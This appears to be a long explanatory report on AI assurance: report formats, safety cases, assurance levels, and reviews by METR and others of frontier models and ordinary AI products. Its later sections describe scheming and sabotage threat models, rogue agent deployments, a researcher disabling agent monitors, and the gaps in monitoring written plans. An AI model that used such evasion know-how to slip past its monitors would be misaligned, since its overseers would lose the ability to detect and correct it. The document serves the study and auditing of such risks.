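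Researchers can learn more when a comparable record exists for people. Jang compared the share of each type of crash in federal reports on automated cars with the share in police-reported human crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck it, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often. These results can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than people do.

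Incident reports also reflect the habits of whoever files them. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which only the other vehicle did, although the automated car was usually the one that had been hit. This is probably because operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Treating a tow as a sign of a serious crash would therefore make the automated cars look worse than they are.

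## How an assurance report is built and read

The hospital's validator found no failures on 3,000 ordinary urgent letters, but found one small group of letters on which the assistant fails badly. The results from 1,000 graded summaries were inconclusive. The board will probably read one page about these tests. Someone who saw none of the testing has to work out from that page what the supplier claimed, how hard the validator tried to refute it, and what nobody checked.

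AI evaluators have no common format for such reports. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), notes that disclosure norms differ between developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers. For accountants, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international rules, and its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) lists what an assurance report on anything other than historical financial information must contain. Brundage and colleagues propose similar contents for AI audits.

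### From the claim to management's response

The report starts with the claim and the name of whoever made it. It then gives the system's version and operating conditions, which are easy to get wrong. Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole from one part. An auditor might examine a company's safest product and overlook a riskier one. The model might also stay the same while someone changes its instructions, filters or data sources. For the referral assistant, the validator should therefore record the settings and the scanning software as well as the model's version number.

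The criteria are the tolerances and the written rules for what counts as "urgent" or an "important fact". If they suit only one purpose, the IAASB requires a warning in the report that the results may not suit other purposes.

The section on work done should also cover access, including anything the validator asked for and didn't get. Brundage and colleagues want each exclusion listed with its reason, such as lack of money or a refusal by the company. If a company refuses without a good reason, they think auditors should count the refusal against it. Under IAASB's rules, a validator who uses clinicians to label the letters remains fully responsible for the conclusion. IAASB's (2026) amendments on the use of outside experts apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

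Findings should appear in order of severity, so that a rare fault that delays a cancer diagnosis comes before a common one that misspells a clinic's name. The risk estimates and their intervals need a separate section, so that readers don't mistake a test result such as "60 failures in 200" for the hospital's miss rate.

After the conclusion, the validator lists what nobody tested and what would make the conclusion lapse. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a certificate should name the conditions it depends on and be downgraded automatically when one of them changes materially. They admit that nobody has agreed what counts as a material change to an AI system. The hospital can avoid that argument by giving the validator a list of what will trigger a new validation.

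The report ends with recommendations and management's response. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft and reply to its conclusions. They would also record those replies where appropriate, along with how the auditor dealt with them. A useful response names a person and a date for each repair.

The validator also keeps a file that the board never sees. The file meets IAASB's test if an experienced practitioner with no previous connection to the work could understand from it what the validator did, found and decided. If some of the evidence conflicted with the validator's conclusion, the file must explain how the validator dealt with it.

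### Safety cases and how to attack them

A safety case sets out the reasoning behind the report's conclusion. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The argument breaks a broad claim into narrower ones, each supported by evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety outright from claims that hold only under stated constraints. The hospital's case makes a constrained claim, which holds only if staff sort the letters that doctors dictated in a second language.

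| Part of the case | What it says about the assistant | How a reviewer attacks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top claim | Used this way, it marks at most 1 in 1,000 urgent referrals as routine | Look for a case the wording leaves open, such as a letter that arrives with a page missing |
| Argument | Staff sort second-language letters, the assistant sorts the rest, and together these cover every letter | Look for a letter that slips between the groups, such as a second-language letter that nobody marked as one |
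| Evidence about the assistant | No misses in 3,000 letters | Recheck the answer key, look for near-copies, and confirm that the hospital runs the tested version |
| Evidence about the diversion | The software sends every marked letter to a nurse | Count how often doctors forget to mark one |

Safety engineers call a successful or potentially successful attack a *defeater*. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim. In its example, unexpected wind shear higher up is a defeater for the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues drew on 46 papers to list 16 things to record on a card for each defeater, including who raised it and with what expertise, which version it concerns, how serious it is, what risk remains after any fix, and what should reopen the question. They also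 propose keeping the challenges that reviewers rejected, since a later auditor can learn from them. They have tried the method on only two systems, so it is too early to say whether busy reviewers would fill in the cards.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how much these attacks can turn up. Six outsiders spent about a day a week for three months on a safety case published by Google DeepMind, which argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation to do this, and used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of them.

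The reviewers first challenged the top claim. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but they couldn't tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also pointed out that the case relied on the models lacking certain abilities, some of which DeepMind was working to add, so DeepMind needed to explain what would make the case expire.

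Next the reviewers challenged the argument by looking for severe harm that needed no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The Knight loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its case was only about scheming. Even so, the CrowdStrike incident shows that one bad change can do enormous damage under ordinary oversight, and DeepMind needed to explain why a scheming model couldn't get such a change accepted.

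The evidence for that step was thin. DeepMind claimed that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, and labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks DeepMind's case and lists its defeaters in a table. One is that two of the claims rest on the same testing method, so a flaw in the method would undermine both. Another, which is still open, is that working with AI agents may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. More evidence can't close it. An open defeater doesn't mean the case fails, but readers should be told about it.

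Many successful criticisms of an assurance report target the step from a test result to a claim about the world. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind that step: that they have identified all the threats, that the test tasks are good proxies for real ones, and that the testers brought out the model's capabilities. They think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well. The proposal would still help, because a reviewer can challenge a stated assumption much faster than a hidden one.

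### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For *reasonable* assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive conclusion that the claim is fairly stated. For *limited* assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and gives a negative conclusion that nothing came to their attention to suggest the claim is materially wrong.

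A conclusion in the negative form can be true and still give the reader very little information. Suppose a validator interviews the supplier's staff, reads their test records and runs 300 urgent letters through the system without a miss. Nothing has come to the validator's attention, but the miss rate could still be 1 in 100, ten times what the board allows. The IAASB requires a limited assurance report to include a summary of the work and a statement that the engagement gave substantially less assurance than a reasonable assurance engagement would have.

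Neither level of assurance corresponds to a percentage. IAASB notes that practitioners can't ordinarily quantify the level of assurance, which is a matter of professional judgement. The validator's 95 per cent bounds account only for random variation in which test cases were sampled. They don't account for the chance that the answer key is wrong or that the supplier tested a different version, so a report can contain a 95 per cent bound and still give only limited assurance.

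At either level, the practitioner may have to modify the conclusion.

| Conclusion | When the practitioner gives it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified | Something is materially wrong, or the practitioner couldn't check it, but the problem is confined | The claim holds "except for" letters dictated in a second language |
| Adverse | The claim is materially wrong and the problem is pervasive | The assistant misses urgent letters of every kind |
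| Withheld (a "disclaimer") | The practitioner couldn't get enough evidence, and the possible effects are pervasive | The supplier won't let the validator test the version on sale |

The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes an example of each for company sustainability reports, and AI validators could adapt these examples. Practitioners can also give separate conclusions, at different levels of assurance, on different parts of a subject. For the assistant, they could give one conclusion on sorting and another on summaries.

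### Four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They expect higher levels to take more time, require more access and rely less on what the company says. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Example of a conclusion | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only sophisticated testing would reveal, and anything the company conceals | $300,000–$600,000 |
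| AAL-2, moderate | Months | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The auditor can see every major training run and found none undisclosed above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
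| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks and tamper-proof records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They conceded that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under the standards of some other professions.

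A high assurance level means that the auditor is confident in the conclusion, which could still be that the safeguards are terrible. This is easy to forget because the example conclusions are all favourable. Brundage and colleagues say they chose favourable examples because companies will usually have a chance to fix problems before publication.

A higher level on the scale also means both a more thorough examination and one that covers more of the company, which a buyer might want to separate. A hospital that wants a very thorough test of one narrow product has no obvious level to choose. It could still adopt the practice of stating beside each conclusion what the work could not have detected.

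### A template with four ratings

Kim and colleagues offer a report template for AI systems of any kind. An assessor interviews people in each role, from managers to users, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then scores 41 topics in five groups of stages, from the original business case to monitoring the system in use. Each topic gets one score for how people did the work and another for the result, for 82 scores in all. The possible scores are 1 (lagging), 2 (basic), 3 (intermediate) and 4 (industry-leading).

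The rules turn these scores into one of four ratings for each stage.

| What the assessor finds in a stage | Rating for the stage |
| --- | --- |
| Inadequate access to score at least one topic | 1: inadequate access |
| At least one topic lagging | 2: below baseline expectations |
| No topic lagging, but at least one only basic | 3: meets the baseline but not best practice |
| Every topic intermediate or better | 4: meets best practice |

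The whole system gets the rating of its lowest-rated stage, so a supplier can't make up for weak monitoring with excellent data. Hiding a bad file doesn't help either, because the overall rating is 1 if the assessor can't examine a stage.

That last rule causes trouble for products like the referral assistant. Its supplier didn't build the underlying language model and probably can't show anyone the training data. If the assessor can't score the data topics, the whole product gets a 1 however well it performs, and so does nearly every competitor. Some of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed saw a version of this problem and suggested skipping or replacing stages when a company uses someone else's model.

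The rule can also hide a known failing. Suppose the assessor finds that the hospital has no plan for responding to harm, which would earn a 2, but also can't see one file on data collection. The overall rating is then "inadequate access", which doesn't show that the plan is missing. IAASB handles this better by requiring a practitioner who lacks some evidence but also knows of a material error to describe both clearly.

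Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four people about a tool that tagged business documents at a private firm, and seven about a system that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. The interviews revealed problems that a test of the software would have missed. Managers at the firm had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show they were doing something with AI. A designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for", and the tool never went into use. In the housing project, a user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out.

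These trials provide encouraging evidence about the interviews but little about the ratings. Kim and colleagues didn't collect the data, performance results or documents that an assessor needs to score outcomes, so by their own rules both systems would have received a 1. The researchers also applied the framework themselves, so the trials don't show whether two independent assessors would agree. Six outside experts generally thought the framework was sound and easy to learn, though one found it too high-level and another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third party. PwC, which sells assurance, sponsors the university centre that funded the work. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory, which seems right.

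### A specimen for the referral assistant

Here is how the validator's page might look, with the figures from the earlier tests.

| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The supplier claims that the assistant marks at most 1 in 1,000 urgent referrals as routine and omits an important fact from at most 3 in 100 summaries. |
| System and conditions | Version 2.3 with this hospital's settings, on letters from family doctors to this hospital. |
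| Criteria | The board's two tolerances, which match the claim, and the hospital's written rules for "urgent" and "important fact". |
| Work and access | 3,000 urgent letters drawn at random, excluding those dictated in a second language. 200 urgent letters dictated in a second language, most of them written for the test. 1,000 summaries from 50 clinics, graded by a language model whose error rates clinicians had measured. The validator had the finished product but no access to the underlying model or its training data. |
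| Findings, most serious first | (1) The assistant marked 60 of the 200 second-language letters as routine. At their usual share of referrals, that is about 7 urgent patients a year. (2) Some summaries omit important facts. |
| Estimates | Misses if the assistant sorts every letter: 0.6 per 1,000 urgent referrals, upper bound 1.7. Misses if staff sort second-language letters: none found, upper bound 1.0. Defective summaries: 2.6 per cent, interval from zero to nearly 6. |
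| Conclusion | The evidence supports the claim about urgent referrals only if staff sort every letter dictated in a second language, and then only just. It does not show whether the summaries are within tolerance. |
| Not tested | How often doctors will forget to mark second-language letters, how accurately staff will sort them, and whether nurses will pay less attention to letters marked routine. |
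| Lapses if | The supplier changes the model, a laboratory changes its report format, new clinics start referring, the hospital revises its rule for urgency, or four urgent patients are misfiled in a month. |
| Recommendations | Add a tick box for second-language dictation and check its use every month. Tell specialists to open the original letter. Have clinicians read the 40 summaries that the grader flagged and a random sample of the other 960. |
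| Management's response | The medical director will have the tick box in place before launch. The supplier accepts finding 1 and plans a repair, which will need a new test. |

In accountants' terms, the conclusion on sorting is qualified and the one on summaries is withheld.

"Only just" is a fair description, because with second-language letters excluded, the upper bound is about 0.996 misses per 1,000, against a tolerance of 1. If even 1 second-language letter in 100 reached the assistant unmarked, the bound would exceed the tolerance. A few near-copies among the 3,000 letters could have the same effect. A board that wants a wider margin should pay for a larger test, and in the meantime it could let the assistant sort letters on trial while nurses recheck its work.

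The estimate for summaries is the part of the page most likely to mislead. A hurried reader will see 2.6 per cent, compare it with the permitted 3, and conclude that the assistant passed. That's why the conclusion states in words that the assistant did not pass, and why the specialists get an instruction.

### What each reader needs

The board mostly needs the conclusion, its conditions and the worst outcome consistent with the evidence, preferably expressed as a number of patients. An upper bound of 1 in 1,000 means the assistant could misfile up to 12 urgent patients a year, and nearly 6 per cent of summaries is close to 1,200 a month. A regulator also needs to know what was excluded, what access was refused and when the conclusion lapses, because it may read the report long after the supplier has changed the product. The supplier's engineers need the causes of each failure and enough detail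 to reproduce it, but not the full set of test letters.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and senior executives, and sometimes to regulators. Other staff and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. Patients would probably also want to know whether a person reads their letter, and whom to call if they hear nothing.

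Experiments on sustainability reports suggest that readers will misunderstand some of this. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) showed 110 experienced auditors and 117 business students, who stood in for ordinary investors, a company's water-use figures and an assurance report on them. The report gave either limited or reasonable assurance. Both groups trusted the figures less with limited assurance, but the students lowered their confidence less than the auditors did. With reasonable assurance, the two groups' confidence didn't differ significantly. The statistical evidence for this pattern is modest. However, all participants had to answer questions about the report's wording correctly before continuing, so people who skim a real report may well do worse.

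In an earlier experiment, Janvrin, Dilla and colleagues (2017) reported in *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments* that nonprofessional investors thought limited assurance was stronger than reasonable assurance. The mistake is understandable, since "reasonable" sounds lukewarm in everyday English. Bhaskar and colleagues' checks on the wording may explain why their students got the order right.

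The IAASB relies partly on the summary of work to show readers how much assurance a limited assurance conclusion provides. *Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures* tested this with a report on greenhouse gas emissions. The summary either listed a procedure essential for reasonable assurance or explicitly stated that the practitioner hadn't performed it. Neither significantly affected readers' confidence.

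These experiments tested labels and descriptions of work, not failure rates or intervals, and none involved AI. But they are a good reason not to count on a board to work out how strong a conclusion is from a technical label or a list of procedures. A plain statement such as "We tested too few summaries to know" is harder to misread than "limited assurance".

### Whether to give one overall rating

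An overall rating can hide the weakness that matters most. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using the lowest score as the overall rating, so good results can't cancel out a bad one. But their framework weights every topic equally, so a team with poor paperwork and a team with no way to switch off a harmful model can both get a 2. The lowest score also becomes less informative as the number of scores grows. If a system had a 97 per cent chance of reaching intermediate or better on each of the 82 scores, and the scores were independent, it would have only an 8 per cent chance of an overall 4. Most decent systems would therefore get the same middling rating as mediocre ones.

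The argument for a single answer is that the board has to decide whether to launch the assistant, and its members are less able than the validator to weigh 82 scores against one another. A report without a verdict also lets whoever presents it choose which parts to read aloud. Kim and colleagues also print the rating for each stage and a chart of all the scores, so a careful reader can find the weak point. But a purchasing department that asks every supplier for "a 3 or better" will probably never look at the chart.

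Boards need a clear answer, but it doesn't have to be a grade. "Use it for sorting, provided that staff take the second-language letters, and don't rely on the summaries" is as easy to act on as "3 out of 4", and it includes the decisive weakness. Accountants' "except for" opinions also put the exception in the conclusion itself. Grades are more useful to a buyer comparing fifty suppliers, who can't read every report closely. The buyer could use them to draw up a shortlist and then read the conclusions for the suppliers on it.

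## What published independent assessments have found

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, has published at least five reviews or assessments of the AI developer Anthropic since October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Assessments of ordinary products come mainly from a pilot in Singapore and a law in New York City.

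### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it assesses how much danger its models pose. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the pilot version. Anthropic had claimed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. It also argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

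METR received the unredacted report, an internal critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team and samples of test data. It also interviewed staff and had Anthropic fill in a checklist confirming the most important assumptions. It then rated the evidence and the reasoning behind each claim separately, and graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. METR had no critical objections, meaning none that were likely to change the main conclusion.

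METR's main disagreement was that a model might act on bad motives without stating them in its written reasoning, so Anthropic's tests might not reveal them. METR thought this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, and agreed that the risk was low.

The review led mostly to changes in the report's text. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9 because Anthropic had dealt with many of them. METR also compared the redacted report with the original and judged the redactions reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared a withheld estimate of the increase in computing behind Opus 4.

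In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, METR's review was mostly confirmation, because it checked an argument that relied largely on Anthropic's own tests. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

In March 2026, METR again agreed with Anthropic, this time that the risk of sabotage by the newer Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it had more doubts about the evidence. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, and knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This record is reasonable evidence, but it isn't available to a company deciding whether to release a model.

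The next review, in May 2026, covered Anthropic's claim that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the claim but held that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

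A survey of 16 people can't show much. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had given the same answer, up to 17 per cent of its staff could have disagreed. METR also criticised the survey's framing and coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

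METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report. Its agreement relied on later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic had reached a high-stakes conclusion on weak evidence, which is a more useful finding than METR's agreement.

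Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and METR wrote a second review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR also recommended a larger survey and indicators that give earlier warning. In August, Anthropic published its next risk report, which was 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had also saturated, meaning models now scored too well for the tests to tell them apart.

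### One assessment across four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR chose this threat itself instead of reviewing a company's argument.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and provided non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources, and sorted the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but didn't have the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially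 more robust within months.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a METR researcher's weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher's notes and brainstorming were not monitored. Monitoring them would have exposed the attack almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find such an attack very hard to carry out.

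This reasoning depends on a model having to write its plans where a monitor can read them. A model would probably have to do so for a long and complicated attack, but METR itself objected in October 2025 that a model might not write down its motives. Monitoring written plans may therefore work well against elaborate sabotage but badly against small, habitual sabotage.

METR acknowledged that companies could redact or anonymise their own information and could withdraw silently before approving its release, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and left. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but these choices make the report unsuitable for judging which of the four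 companies is safest. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

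In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The unpublished version of the risk report was less definite. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

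*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the fullest summary of how METR gathered its own evidence. A METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

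METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they had risen since.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
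| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A multiple of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty within a single method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave results as low as 1.1, so the interval understates the overall uncertainty.

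METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might arise because the data understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The ratio also depends on the pace of progress in the earlier period. If that pace was unusually slow, an ordinary year would look like an acceleration. The index measures well-specified tasks, so it may be a poor guide to performance on messier work.

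Access to unreleased models added evidence in this case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that a steady pace with a single jump could explain the scores from released models alone. Adding the unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80 per cent, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase from the old pace to 1.9 times that pace, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

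Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress through better algorithms would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If that matters as much as their labour, the researchers' work would have to speed up by the square of this factor, or four to nine times. After allowing for easy ideas running out faster, Cotra arrives at about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The two figures are close, but this is weak support because it relies on the kind of self-report that METR had criticised in May.

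METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the case for themselves. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The withheld items included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

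METR conceded that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Even with the full evidence, METR described much of the redacted material as open to several plausible interpretations, and Brinsa notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff involved thought a doubling likely. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

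On the same day, 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. "Plausible" seems right, since the main estimate is 1.9 and the interval extends well above and below 2. Cotra went further and read the assessment as evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

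Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe such matters to investors. In the same week as METR's reports, it said in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed another amendment, saying it had determined that the threshold was met (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A document from the day before had said, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

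The timing suggests that METR's work influenced the determination, but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic had most of the same data and its own estimate was already close to 2. The threshold's wording also helped. Because it includes *expected* progress, Anthropic could declare it met without waiting for a measurement clearly above or below 2. That wording suits an early warning but leaves much to the company's judgement. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July 2026 version of the policy as current.

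### A cyber test with a disclosed fault

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* on 1 December 2026. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attack and defence. The institute tested whether OpenAI's two models could take over a well-protected imitation of a company's network without human help. Both did so in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

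The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. It also disclosed that a setup error had given the models more initial access than it intended. This made the task easier, so the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who starts with less access. The result still shows that the models could get from that starting point to full control. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is fair only if that model started with the same access.

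The result covers "every completed run", so it leaves out runs that stopped early, which could be the ones in which a model was struggling. The institute concluded that the result supported the "Critical" rating OpenAI had already given the models' hacking ability.

### Singapore's pilot with ordinary products

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, ran the *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) to find out how outsiders should test products built on generative AI. They paired 17 organisations that used such products with 16 specialist testing firms, across ten industries. As at the hospital, the testers assessed finished products in particular workplaces.

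The organisers drew four practical lessons. Testers had to work out which risks mattered for each use, because general safety benchmarks seldom covered them. They rarely found suitable test data and often had to create it. They learned more by testing the steps inside a product as well as its final output. They needed language models to grade large numbers of answers, but had to check those models' grades against human grades.

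The pilot was meant to develop testing practice, not to rate the products, and its participants were volunteers, so it can't show how reliable generative AI products are in general or how often independent tests find serious faults. Building on the pilot, the organisers opened a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025 and consulted on a starter kit for testing such products.

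### Bias audits in New York City

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of some hiring tools, since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and must publish a summary.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. A long-standing federal rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no pass mark and doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio. The law also doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool picks good employees. By the definitions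 used for the referral assistant, this is an evaluation rather than an audit.

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, which means fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted one, and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants.

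The other 95 per cent weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website uses no such tool, has concluded that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. They also can't treat the published ratios as typical, because employers with bad results have the most reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

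Official checks also missed possible violations. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but received only two in about two years. This may be partly because the city's helpline misdirected calls about the law, as it did with three-quarters of the auditors' test calls.

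The Comptroller's check resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, where a second team repeated the auditors' pollution measurements. But the New York check tested the enforcers, not the auditors, so nobody has yet established on a similar scale whether the 18 published audits were accurate.

### Findings that led to changes

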